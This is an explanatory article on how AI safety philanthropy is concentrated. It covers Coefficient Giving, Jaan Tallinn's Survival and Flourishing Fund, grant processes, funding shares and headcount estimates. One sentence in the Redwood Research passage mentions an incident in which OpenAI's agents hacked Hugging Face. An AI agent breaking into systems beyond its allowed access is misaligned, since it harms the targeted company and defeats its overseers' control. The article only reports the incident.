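# Concentration of AI safety funding in a few donors and grantmakers

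## Who pays for AI safety work and who decides

The AI safety field consists of the people and organisations that work to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Much of the research concerns alignment, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* as how to build and deploy AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human control. Other people in the field test what new models can do, draft policy or teach newcomers. Roughly 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025. That figure counts only staff at organisations that focus on AI safety, so it leaves out many academics.

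Most AI safety work earns no revenue, so it depends on funders. AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind fund their own safety teams, including alignment researchers, and choose the projects. Outsiders mostly estimate the cost of these teams by multiplying the number of staff by a plausible salary plus overheads.

Governments also pay for safety work. AISI employs researchers directly and runs the Alignment Project, a grant programme that launched in July 2025 and later announced its first 60 awards, chosen from more than 800 applications. Only part of the programme's £27 million is public money. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. By August 2026, AISI was warning on the programme's web page that it probably wouldn't run a similar one that year. In the United States, Open Philanthropy, a private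 grantmaking organisation, supplied $5 million of the $20 million that the National Science Foundation announced for AI safety research in 2023 and 2024.

Philanthropy pays for most of the independent nonprofits. Cari Tuna, one of the field's main donors, made the usual argument for this funding in the Stanford PACS interview *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. She said that companies have very strong commercial reasons to make AI more capable and no comparable reason to make sure that society adopts it safely. Most of the philanthropic money has come from a few fortunes, and a few dozen people have decided where it went.

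### The three fortunes

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana, launched the foundation Good Ventures with his wife, Cari Tuna, in 2011 (Carbonara, *Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz*, 2025). They have given away more than $5 billion across all causes and have funded AI safety since 2015. Good Ventures has no staff and relies on the recommendations of Open Philanthropy, which the couple co-founded and which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

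Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, made his first fortune as one of the engineers who built Skype. Since 2019 he has given mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grant process in which a panel of invited recommenders evaluates applicants. Tallinn reported $51 million in grants for 2024 in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 philanthropy overview*.

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was the main funder of the FTX Future Fund. The fund started making grants in February 2022 and stopped that November, when FTX went bankrupt. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

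### How a grant gets from donor to recipient

Suppose a young nonprofit wants $800,000 to hire three researchers for two years. Its most likely source is Coefficient Giving, by far the largest funder in the field, whose *Grantmaking Process* describes the steps that would follow.

Coefficient's staff find most recipients themselves and only occasionally open a call for proposals, so a nonprofit may not need to apply. The process often starts when a staff member, called the grant investigator, contacts the nonprofit. If their first conversation goes well, the investigator writes a short note to senior colleagues to check that Coefficient is interested before anybody spends much time on the details.

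If the senior colleagues agree, the investigation begins. It usually takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the nonprofit's time. The investigator asks what the researchers will do, why it would matter, what could go wrong, and what the nonprofit would do with a smaller or larger sum. The last question matters because a grantmaker can change a proposal as well as accept or reject it, for example by suggesting an extra hire or making the second year's money conditional on the first year's results.

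The investigator then sends a fuller written recommendation to a manager and senior leaders, who discuss it and decide, often within a week or two. The nonprofit normally plays no part in this stage. If they approve the grant, Coefficient calls this "conditional approval."

The company that employs most of Coefficient's staff generally doesn't pay grants. It formally recommends them to a body that does, such as the Good Ventures Foundation, Coefficient's own public charity, or an outside charity that holds donors' money in accounts and pays it out on advice. That body does the legal checks and can legally refuse a grant, but more than 99.5% of conditionally approved grants have gone through, and in most of the exceptions the recipient had asked to cancel or postpone. In 2024, the last stage before payment took a median of 22 days for an American nonprofit and 76 days for a university outside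 the United States.

The nonprofit usually doesn't have to write a report. The investigator checks in, often every six months, and as the money runs down the funder investigates again to consider renewing the grant. This second investigation can be quicker, and it focuses mostly on what the nonprofit has done since the last grant.

So the advisory organisation makes the decision that counts, at conditional approval. The donors choose which kinds of work to fund, and they have a say in who runs the organisation. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, Tuna chairs the four-member board of the company that employs the investigators, and Moskovitz holds another seat.

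### Where one person's judgement settles it

Grant decisions often aren't made by committee, even when the process has several stages and several readers. Helen Toner, who managed Open Philanthropy's grant process in its early years, explained in *Our Grantmaking So Far* that a program officer (a grantmaker whom a foundation employs to cover one field) decided whether to pursue each opportunity they heard about. Nobody above the officer reviewed the proposals the officer dropped. Rejecting a proposal at this stage is the easiest decision for one person to make alone, and probably the hardest for anyone else to notice.

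The officer also had a good deal of freedom over which grants to approve. By March 2017 Open Philanthropy had set this out in its "50/40/10 rule". Senior staff had to understand and agree with the case for at least half of an officer's grantmaking. For up to another 40%, it was enough that they could easily imagine agreeing if they knew more. The last 10% did not have to meet either test, but still had to pass basic checks against grants that would put the organisation itself at risk. An officer with $20 million a year could therefore make up to $8 million in grants that had not persuaded senior staff, and up to $2 million more that had to pass only the basic checks.

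This was deliberate. Toner argued that if many people must understand a grant, it has to rest on evidence that many people can check, and the most valuable grants in a young field often don't have such evidence yet. A single well-informed person can act on context that would take weeks to explain. Tuna makes a similar argument today, and says that trusting expert grantmakers is a large part of how she and her husband handle uncertainty.

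The drawback is that one person's blind spot becomes a blind spot in the funding. Personal ties also matter more. Coefficient Giving acknowledges in its conflict-of-interest policy that investigators are often close to the other funders and the grantees in their area, and requires each investigator to keep a list of relationships that could cause a conflict. Disclosure helps with ties that people recognise as conflicts, but it helps less with the fact that people fund those whose work they know.

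Certain senior staff at Coefficient still have a small pool of money for "discretionary" grants that skip the standard approval. Since 2026, a typical grant has needed active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator.

A regranting programme gives chosen individuals a budget and lets them recommend grants on their own judgement. Manifund, an online platform that runs such a programme, lists a $150,000 grant to Lyptus Research, an early-stage group in Sydney. One regrantor, Joel Becker, supplied the entire sum, though he wrote in his public note on the grant that colleagues' views weighed extremely heavily in the decision.

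### Money, judgement and dependence

Concentrated funding can refer to three things that can vary independently, though people who worry about it tend to conflate them. Concentration of money is the share of all funding that comes from the largest few donors. Concentration of judgement is the share of all funding that the same few people direct, regardless of whose money it is. Dependence is the share of a single recipient's income that comes from one source.

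A field can have several donors while each organisation in it depends on only one. In a hypothetical field of fifty equal-sized organisations, five donors each give $10 million a year, and each covers the whole budget of ten organisations. Each donor supplies 20% of the field's money, but every organisation gets all its income from a single donor, so ten organisations close if one donor goes bankrupt.

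If the donors pool their $50 million and hire one adviser to distribute it, the largest donor still provides 20% of the money, and each organisation's dependence on any one donor falls from 100% to 20%. If one donor then goes bankrupt, every organisation loses a fifth of its budget, and perhaps none closes. But the adviser now directs all of the money, so an organisation that loses the adviser's confidence loses all its funding at once and has no other donor to ask.

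The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has concentrated money but dispersed judgement. In the round covered by its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, Jaan Tallinn was the only funder, but twelve recommenders estimated how much good extra money would do at each applicant, and their estimates, together with his, determined the result. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) is closer to the opposite. It collects money from several donors and has one member of staff, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, an online digest of who funds what.

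Both money and judgement are concentrated at Coefficient Giving. Good Ventures is still its main source of money, and Coefficient's staff also advise dozens of other AI safety funders, according to their recruitment appeal, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. A new donor who takes that advice makes the money less concentrated, but the judgement stays about as concentrated as before. By one rough estimate from March 2026, only 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants full time. The bulletin's staff figures, which seem to include more than investigators, add up to about 110 people at eleven funders, 70 of them at Coefficient.

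Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, described Redwood Research, a technical nonprofit, as running on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, work that calls for independence. Redwood doesn't depend on OpenAI for its budget, but it relies heavily on Coefficient and would probably have to shrink a lot if Coefficient withdrew its support.

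Grantees with several funders can also depend on one source of money, because some funders give to others. In 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, received about 40% of its income from Open Philanthropy. A researcher with a grant from each therefore relied to a fair extent on a single source.

### What would have happened otherwise

These measures don't show how much of the field's growth came from a few people's decisions. That requires estimating counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened with a grant and what would have happened without it. Anyone can look up the actual outcome, but the alternative never happened, so any claim about it has to rest on argument.

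Timaeus, a group that studies the inner workings of neural networks, shows why a grant's effect is hard to judge. In August 2023 four Manifund regrantors gave it $143,000, its first funding. It grew and later merged into Resolution, a new alignment organisation for which Coefficient has approved $160 million. Manifund's appeal for donations, *Regranting in 2026*, presents this as a success for regranting. It may well be one, but the payment records don't show what would have happened without the grant. If another funder would have stepped in three months later, the grant only started the work three months sooner. If the founders would have given up and taken other jobs, the grant's effect was everything the organisation did, minus the good they would have done in those jobs.

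Grantmakers try to find out whether a recipient could get the money elsewhere. Toner listed this among the final questions for any grant, and Open Philanthropy sometimes offered only part of the sum to see whether others would supply the rest. This is a sensible test, but other funders may hold back because they expect the largest one to pay.

A donor's share of a field's funding is a poor guide to how much of the field's growth the donor caused. If a donor pays half of a field's salaries, but four in five of those people would have found other money for the same work, the field would be only 10% smaller without the donor. But a small early grant may account for far more of the growth than its share of the money, since later and larger funders can only support organisations that already exist.

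The effect of Good Ventures' money is distinct from the effect of the grantmakers who allocate it. Without the money, the loss would be whatever other donors would not have replaced. If different grantmakers had allocated the same money, the loss or gain would be the difference between their choices and the ones actually made. By 2026 the supply of grantmakers had become the tighter limit, at least according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, which names staff time as the main obstacle to doing more. Coefficient was hiring when it published this, so it had some reason to stress the point. But it had also closed an open call for proposals to free staff to seek out founders, which an organisation short of money rather than people would have had little reason to do.

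When a large funder suddenly disappears, as FTX did in November 2022, researchers can see which recipients find other funding and which close. This is the closest thing to an experiment on how the field would have developed with different donors.

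## How much of the money came from a few sources, 2014 to 2026

In 2014 two organisations did almost all the work on AI safety: the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small nonprofit. Together they spent $1.75 million. In 2026 a single funder, Coefficient Giving, expects to commit more than $1 billion. Nobody kept one set of accounts for the years in between, so the field's funding history has to come from several people's counts, which include different things.

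### The annual totals

The 2014 figure comes from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). This charity promotes effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. In February 2017 CEA also published estimates of $3.3 million for 2015 and $6.6 million for 2016, and forecast $9.1 million for 2017. The estimates cover organisations explicitly trying to reduce the danger from machine superintelligence. They include companies' spending, which CEA guessed at $300,000 per researcher. CEA tried to count money in the year it was spent, which most later counts don't do.

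While still small, the field relied heavily on a few gifts. In 2015, Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit, according to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. That was about three times what the whole field spent that year. By the end of 2016, most of the money for academic technical work came through the institute's research grants. The academic grants were due to end in 2018, and the Centre for Effective Altruism warned that funding might then drop sharply.

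The next estimate is $40 million for 2019, from *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice. It counts only donors who gave under the banner of effective altruism. It averages Open Philanthropy's grants over 2017 to 2019, because many of them covered three years or more and a single year's total could be misleadingly high or low. It then adds a share of a guessed $30 million a year that other donors gave to AI and related causes. The text calls the figures extremely rough.

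Part of the jump from $9 million to $40 million is due to the change of method. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million, more than three times CEA's forecast for the entire field that year. Averaged over three years, that grant would account for $10 million of the $40 million. CEA's method would have counted it only as OpenAI's researchers did safety work, and very few of them did.

McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates that in 2023 Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million, SFF about $30 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund about $4 million, assuming that two thirds of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants concerned AI. The FTX Future Fund, which had given roughly $32 million to AI safety in 2022, no longer existed. McAleese also estimated that safety teams at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the startup Conjecture cost about $32 million a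 year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The range is wide because nobody outside the companies knew how many people to count, and the estimate for OpenAI was between 5 and 20.

Open Philanthropy accounted for about 57% of what the three philanthropic funds gave in 2023, or about 41% of the total if the company teams are included.

Coefficient Giving reported in September 2026 that it had committed $168 million in 2024, when it was called Open Philanthropy, and $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. These totals cover technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, which means training and supporting people who want to join the field.

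Funding for technical research grew fastest. Coefficient Giving's grants for it rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). McAleese's figure for 2023 is also $46 million, but it covers a wider set of grants. Coefficient's total for 2024 is more than three and a half times McAleese's for 2023. Some of the difference is real growth, but some probably reflects a broader definition, and possibly grants that the public database never listed.

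### Coefficient's share in 2025 and 2026

Manifund's *AI safety funder bulletin*, as of 1 November 2026, is the most complete recent list of funders. It gives each funder's AI safety grantmaking for 2025 and expected grantmaking for 2026.

Several of the names are new. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and recommends grants to them. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit. The Astralis Foundation, in the UK, pools money from more than a dozen donors. Lightcone Commons is a new grant process modelled on SFF's.

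| Funder | 2025 ($m) | Share | 2026, expected ($m) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72.2% | 1,000 | 54.0% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13.5% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 10.6% | 200 | 10.8% |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5.3% | 100 | 5.4% |
| Astralis Foundation | not listed | – | 100 | 5.4% |
| SFF | 35 | 6.2% | 64 | 3.5% |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0% | 45 | 2.4% |
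| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 2.6% | 40 | 2.2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 1.8% | 20 | 1.1% |
| Smaller funders | 7 | 1.3% | 33 | 1.8% |
| Total | 566 | | 1,852 | |

Economists often summarise this sort of table with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of each funder's share of the total. The index is 1 if one funder provides all the money and 0.1 if ten funders provide equal amounts.

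For 2025, Coefficient's squared share is 0.52 and the seven other funders with grants that year add 0.02, for an index of 0.54. For 2026, Coefficient contributes 0.29, the OpenAI Foundation 0.02 and the other eleven funders another 0.02, for an index of 0.33. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same index, which was 1.9 in 2025 and is 3.0 in 2026.

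The money seems to be spreading out. Coefficient is more than doubling its giving, but the other funders on the list expect theirs to grow faster. Their combined total rises from $157 million to $852 million.

The OpenAI Foundation makes up a large part of that increase, but its figure is one of the least reliable in the table. The foundation said in June 2026 that it was working to finalise more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience. Manifund's $250 million is an estimate based on that statement, and by 1 November the foundation hadn't published a list of the grants. Its programme also includes biological and cyber defence and AI's effect on young people, and some of that work may fall outside AI safety. Without the OpenAI Foundation, Coefficient's share for 2026 is 62% and the index is 0.42, which is equivalent to 2.4 funders of equal size.

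Other 2026 figures are forecasts too, and forecasts in this area have been poor. Coefficient Giving wrote in its March 2026 letter that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, but six months later that giving was on track to nearly triple. SFF estimated that its main 2026 round would recommend $14 million to $28 million, but it recommended $63 million. Longview's $200 million was a target in hiring materials that it has since taken down. These misses affect measured concentration in both directions, since some involve Coefficient and others involve its smaller peers.

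Funding became more concentrated between 2023 and 2025, before it started to become less so. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient, provided about 57% of the money from McAleese's three funds in 2023. Its share among the same three funders (Coefficient, SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund) was 92% in 2025. Over those two years, SFF grew a little, the Long-Term Future Fund shrank to $1.2 million, and Coefficient's total rose many times over. Some of that rise comes from differences in what was counted, but Coefficient's 2025 share is still 81% if only its $157 million for technical research is included.

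Lewars (2026), who runs an advisory firm for major donors, says in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* that Coefficient gives at least ten times as much as almost any other AI safety funder. In Manifund's table, Coefficient gave at least ten times as much as SFF, Macroscopic or any smaller funder in 2025, but only about seven times as much as Longview. In 2026 the claim doesn't hold for Longview or the OpenAI Foundation.

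Lewars instead asks whether anyone else could pay most of a grantee's budget if its main funder left. Funding totals don't measure this dependence. By one estimate, organisations that Good Ventures was willing to fund often got about 80% of their money from it around the end of 2024.

Coefficient recently agreed to give Redwood Research more than $70 million over two years, or about $35 million a year. In 2025 only one other funder in the table gave enough in total to take over a grant of that size. In 2026 seven other funders expect to give enough, but for three of them (SFF, Lightcone Commons and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund) the grant would take more than half of the year's money.

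### Counting donors instead of funders

Each row of Manifund's table shows which organisation recommended or distributed the money, so the 72% measures how concentrated grantmaking decisions were in 2025. Measuring the concentration of funding sources requires knowing whose money paid for the grants.

Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, through Good Ventures, but other donors have become more important. In 2025 Coefficient directed more than $1 billion across all its causes, which range from malaria to farm animals. More than $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures, more than double the previous year's amount. Coefficient had also been looking for such donors for its AI work, and in October 2025, when it was still called Open Philanthropy, it published an appeal titled *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*.

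The letter does not show how AI funding was split between Good Ventures and outside donors. If outside donors paid for a fifth of the AI grants, the same share as for all grants, Good Ventures supplied about $327 million of AI safety money in 2025, or 58% of the listed total. If they paid for none of the AI grants, its share was 72%. If all $200 million from outside donors went to AI, its share was only 37%, but that is very unlikely because Coefficient's partners also give to global health and other causes. An estimate from late 2024 put Good Ventures at more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety, which fits the middle of this range.

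The 2026 count must also include what Moskovitz gives through other channels. He is paying $29 million of SFF's main round, and when Lightcone Commons launched he was expected to put about $5 million into its first round. Adding that $34 million raises his and Tuna's share by less than two percentage points. The assumption about how much Coefficient's other donors give makes a much bigger difference. The couple's share of all the listed money in 2026 is 45% if those donors supply a fifth of Coefficient's AI money, and 56% if they supply none.

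Tallinn's share has fallen, although he is giving more. In 2025 he paid for SFF's main round, and SFF's $35 million was 6% of the listed total. In 2026 he is giving $34 million through SFF and has offered up to $10 million for the first round of Lightcone Commons, which together would be about 2.4% of the total. His money and Moskovitz and Tuna's together come to between 64% and 78% of the total in 2025, and between 47% and 58% in 2026.

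Calculating a Herfindahl index by donor would require knowing who gave to Longview, Astralis and the other pooled funds, and most of those names aren't public. Including them probably wouldn't change the measured concentration much. Even if one person had given all the money from both Longview and Astralis in 2026, that person would account for 16% of the total, well behind Moskovitz and Tuna. Astralis says it has many donors and none is dominant, so the largest share from any one of these donors is surely lower.

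This also means that Good Ventures now pays for a little less of the grant money than Coefficient's staff direct. In 2025, on the middle assumption, Good Ventures paid for 58% of the listed grants and Coefficient's staff directed 72%.

### What the totals miss and what they count twice

Money committed in one year is often spent over several. Coefficient's recent awards include $160 million for Resolution, the new alignment organisation; more than $70 million over two years for Redwood; and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI. Together these come to almost $300 million, most of which the recipients will spend after 2026. Similarly, Open Philanthropy made an $11 million, five-year grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley in 2021. Counting that grant by award date overstates funding for academic safety research in 2021 and understates it in the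 following four years.

If grantees spend half of each Coefficient commitment in the year of the award and half in the next, its commitments of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and $1 billion in 2026 would lead to spending of about $260 million in 2025 and $675 million in 2026. If other funders' grants were all spent within the year, Coefficient's share of 2026 spending would be about 44%, compared with 54% of commitments. Actual spending schedules vary, and other funders also make multi-year grants, so the true share is probably between the two.

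The public records are also incomplete. Manifund got its $409 million for 2025 by adding up two lists on Coefficient's website, one with $324 million from the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and one with $85 million from a fund for opportunities in global catastrophic risk. But Coefficient says it committed $351 million that year to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, which is more than the first list contains. The gap is much larger for 2026. By the autumn the two lists showed about $287 million, less than Coefficient committed in August alone. They omitted the Resolution grant, Coefficient's largest ever for AI safety.

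The lists' totals for past years also change. The catastrophic risk fund's total for 2025 fell from $97 million to $85 million over two weeks in September 2026, apparently because Coefficient had changed the dates or categories of some grants. That fund may also pay for work that isn't about AI, and without it Coefficient's 2025 share falls to 67%. The 2026 figure may include work outside AI too, since Manifund describes it as money for catastrophic risks in general. If it includes the more than $150 million that Coefficient had given to biosecurity by September, the AI share would be closer to 50%. However, Coefficient expects to pass $1 billion without counting biosecurity, which suggests the AI share is higher than that.

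Some smaller funders publish almost nothing. *Trace* (2026), Manifund's database of grants, draws on funders' websites, tax filings and recipients' disclosures, and where a funder doesn't report its donations the compilers make their best guess. Software tags most of the grants by cause, and the compilers warn that the tags may be wrong. For the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, one of the hardest cases, the database itemises 9% of estimated giving and covers the rest with a lump sum. It puts the fund's 2026 giving at $25 million, while Manifund's bulletin forecasts $40 million. The $15 million gap hardly affects Coefficient's share, but it would matter a great deal when comparing the smaller funders with one another.

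Double counting has the opposite effect, making the field look bigger and more varied than it is. Some entries in the table include money from other entries. BlueDot Impact, which trains newcomers to the field, expects to make about $11 million in grants in 2026, and it received a $25.6 million grant from Coefficient in 2025. The tactical fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. The Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons before it closed. Removing these overlaps lowers the 2026 total by about $16 million and changes Coefficient's share by less than half a percentage point.

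Longview could be a more serious overlap. McAleese left it out of the 2024 count because much of its money seemed to come from Open Philanthropy. If all of Longview's $60 million in 2025 had come from Coefficient, the total without double counting would be $506 million and Coefficient's share 81%. That is the largest the overlap could be. Longview mainly advises other wealthy donors and has grown quickly since 2024, so most of its money probably has other sources by now.

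Leaving out companies and governments has a larger effect than any of this. The bulletin covers organisations that people can apply to, donate to or work for as grantmakers. It excludes the salaries AI companies pay their own safety researchers, as well as Nvidia's October 2026 promise of computing time worth $250 million over five years for safety research in the UK. The current cost of company safety teams isn't public. If the companies employed 500 safety staff in total at $600,000 each, the cost McAleese assumed for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2023, that would add $300 million to the 2026 total and lower Coefficient's share to 46%. Both the staff number and the cost per person are guesses, and the cost is probably too low for 2026.

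AI companies' internal spending belongs in an estimate of how much the world spends on AI safety, but not in an estimate of how much is available to independent nonprofits, because a company's internal budget doesn't help a group like Redwood. Without company spending, Coefficient's share in 2025 was between two thirds and four fifths under most reasonable definitions. Its share in 2026 is likely to be between 45% and 65%, though this estimate is less certain.

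### Headcount and money

The field's headcount has grown too. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) compares an earlier count of about 400 full-time staff in 2022 with about 1,100 in 2025. Technical staff rose from 300 to 600, and policy, governance and advocacy staff from 100 to 500.

Both counts have weaknesses. The 2025 estimate relies on a judgement about each organisation, based on staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. Commenters pointed out dozens of organisations that seemed to be missing. One noticed that the estimates for past years had risen with each revision, and suggested that the current number of technical staff might be 50% to 100% higher than estimated, or 900 to 1,200 rather than 600.

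The growth rates are even less reliable. Growing from 400 to 1,100 in three years is about 40% a year, but the same analysis reports 21% a year for technical staff since 2010 and about 30% for the rest. One reason is that its model gives every organisation its present size in every year since it was founded, so it includes 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, when the company had just started. This inflates the early totals and makes growth look slower.

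Money seems to have grown faster than headcount. The three philanthropic funds in McAleese's count gave about $80 million in 2023 and about $445 million in 2025. Some of the difference comes from wider definitions, and some from multi-year grants, which count in full when they are made even though the staff they pay for arrive over several years. Costs per person are also rising. Coefficient has been encouraging grantees to ask for more computing power and to pay higher salaries so they can compete with AI companies for staff.

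Funding and staff both grew, but this doesn't show that the money caused the growth in staff. Campos and Schiff come close to saying that it did. They report that Open Philanthropy had given $330 million to the field by 2023 and say that it is difficult to overstate how important this was, since it paid for training programmes, fellowships, conferences and new organisations. That is good evidence that Open Philanthropy's money reached most parts of the field, but we can't tell from it how many of the staff would have found other money, or worked on AI safety without it.

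Money and headcount may have risen together for another reason. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the public and politicians began to pay attention to AI risks, which brought more job applicants to the field and led funders to expand their budgets. Both would then have grown even if the grants had little effect on who joined. The number of policy and advocacy staff started rising faster around 2023, which fits this explanation, but it also fits the increase in Open Philanthropy's policy grants at about the same time.

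Funding can also grow because the field has grown, since grantmakers can only fund teams that exist or people who are ready to start one. Coefficient attributes its 2025 increase in technical grants partly to improved opportunities. Its staff thought that better AI models had made practical safety experiments easier, and that funding and talent had become the main limits on progress.

The timing doesn't settle it either. The number of technical staff began to rise quickly around 2020, well before Coefficient's largest commitments, and most of the people the 2026 money will pay hadn't been hired by the 2025 count. The headcount also includes researchers at AI companies, whose jobs don't depend on philanthropic grants.

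## Jaan Tallinn's giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Jaan Tallinn came to AI safety around 2009, after reading essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He became a MIRI donor, then in 2012 founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees. In 2014 he founded the Future of Life Institute with the physicist Max Tegmark and several others.

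All three soon had other support. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was a major donor to MIRI in the same years. The Cambridge centre started with seed money from Tallinn but was housed at a university, and Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million within a year of its founding. Still, the field spent only $1.75 million in 2014, so a gift of $175,000 was a tenth of the total, and one donor could make a big difference with sums that would be very small by today's standards.

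In 2019 Tallinn began paying for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which hands much of the choice of recipients to other people.

### How the S-process divides the money

The S in "S-process" stands for simulation. Tallinn invites a panel of recommenders to review the applications. For each applicant they might support, recommenders enter a curve into SFF's software showing how much good they think each additional dollar would do. The curve falls to zero where they think more money would not help. The recommenders read one another's notes, argue and revise their curves. Tallinn reads the notes, watches recordings of the discussions, and draws the same kind of curve for each recommender, showing how much he values letting that person direct each additional dollar.

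Suppose a donor has $200,000, and two recommenders, Ruth and Omar, have assessed a research lab, a training course and a policy group. To keep the arithmetic simple, the money moves in blocks of $50,000, though the real software uses much smaller steps. The numbers below are the value per dollar of each successive block.

| | First $50,000 | Second $50,000 | Third $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, on the lab | 10 | 7 | 4 |
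| Ruth, on the course | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Ruth, on the policy group | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Omar, on the lab | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Omar, on the course | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Omar, on the policy group | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Donor, on letting Ruth decide | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Donor, on letting Omar decide | 7 | 4 | 2 |

The software gives each block to whichever recommender the donor values more at that point, then passes it to the applicant that the recommender values most.

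The donor values letting Ruth allocate the first two blocks at 10 and 8, and she gives both to the lab. Letting her allocate a third would be worth only 5, so Omar gets the next block, at 7, and gives it to the policy group. Ruth gets the last block because the donor values her next decision at 5 and Omar's at 4. She rates more money for the lab at 4 and a first block for the course at 6, so she gives it to the course. The lab ends up with $100,000, and the policy group and the course get $50,000 each.

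The donor can now ask what an extra $50,000 would do. It would go to Omar, who would have liked to fund the start of the course, but Ruth's allocation already covers that. He rates more money for the course at 4 and more for the policy group at 5, so the policy group would get it. The donor sees this before committing any money, and can stop at any amount, including zero.

The split depends heavily on the donor's view of the recommenders. If the donor swapped the last two rows and trusted Omar the way they had trusted Ruth, the same $200,000 would put $100,000 into the policy group and only $50,000 into the lab, even if neither recommender changed a number. Omar can't get the same result by multiplying all his scores by ten, because the software compares his scores only with each other.

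This differs from averaging the recommenders' scores. A donor with $100,000 who let each recommender direct half would fund the lab and the policy group. A donor who averaged the scores would fund the lab (7.5) and the course (6) but not the policy group (5), although it is Omar's clear favourite. According to SFF (2022), the S-process is designed to fund projects that at least one recommender is excited about ahead of projects that every recommender finds acceptable.

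The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) reports that it recommended $1,607,000 for MIRI in 2025, of which $1,561,000 came from the three recommenders on one of the panel's three tracks. The six people on the largest track, including MIRI's president, Nate Soares, accounted for the other $46,000. SFF also runs a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", which averages all the recommenders' curves and which the donor can back like any other recommender. It accounted for $3.6 million of the $34.3 million recommended.

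The example also shows how Ruth could game the process. Suppose the donor gives $250,000, and Ruth guesses that Omar will pay for the course if she doesn't, so she enters a zero for it. Her last block then goes to the lab, and Omar's last block starts funding the course. The lab gets $150,000 instead of $100,000, and the policy group loses $50,000. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Oliver Habryka, who helped build the S-process and runs the company behind the forum LessWrong, told Chen that the funder should respond to this kind of gaming by moving last, after checking whose reasoning was honest. That relies heavily on the funder's diligence, since Ruth's zero could also be a sincere opinion.

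### Speculation Grants

SFF usually runs one main round a year, which is too slow for a group that needs to pay staff next month, so it lets chosen individuals, called Speculators, approve grants between rounds. SFF (2025) reported about 40 Speculators with a combined budget of about $20 million, up from $4 million when the programme started. A typical budget is $400,000, and the average is about $500,000. All of the money came from Tallinn. A Speculator can approve a grant alone, and an applicant can get a decision within a week, though SFF sets no deadline.

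A Speculation Grant counts as an advance on the next round's recommendation. A group that receives $50,000 from a Speculator gets another $70,000 if the round recommends $120,000, and keeps the full $50,000 if the round recommends only $30,000. In 2025 the nonprofit Secure AI Project had received $520,000 in Speculation Grants by the time the round recommended $383,000 for it. Across the round, such excesses totaled $590,000.

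Tallinn's recommenders then grade the Speculators. In SFF's example, Alice has a budget of $200,000 and spends $50,000 on one grant. In the next round, that grant is worth $33,000 based on the recommenders' curves, measured against the best dollar in the round. Tallinn decides how much to spend refilling all the Speculators' budgets, and here he chooses three times the total value of their grants. Alice gets back 3 × $33,000 = $99,000, so her new budget is $200,000 − $50,000 + $99,000 = $249,000. If the recommenders had judged the grant worthless, her budget would have been $150,000. If Alice is also a recommender, the software excludes her own scores when grading her.

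This rewards people who find good projects early, but also people who predict what the panel will like, so over several rounds more of the money should go to Speculators who share the panel's taste. SFF says Alice is free to spend on things the panel is unlikely to value, but if she did, she would have less to spend each year.

Speculators have more influence than their budgets suggest, because a Speculation Grant also guarantees an applicant a place in the main round. More than 95% of the applications that recommenders evaluated in past rounds had received one. Recommenders can now admit applicants without one, but Habryka wrote in 2026 that he wouldn't feel comfortable telling anyone the grant was meaningfully optional. An applicant whom none of the 40 speculators knows or likes therefore has a poor chance of reaching the recommenders.

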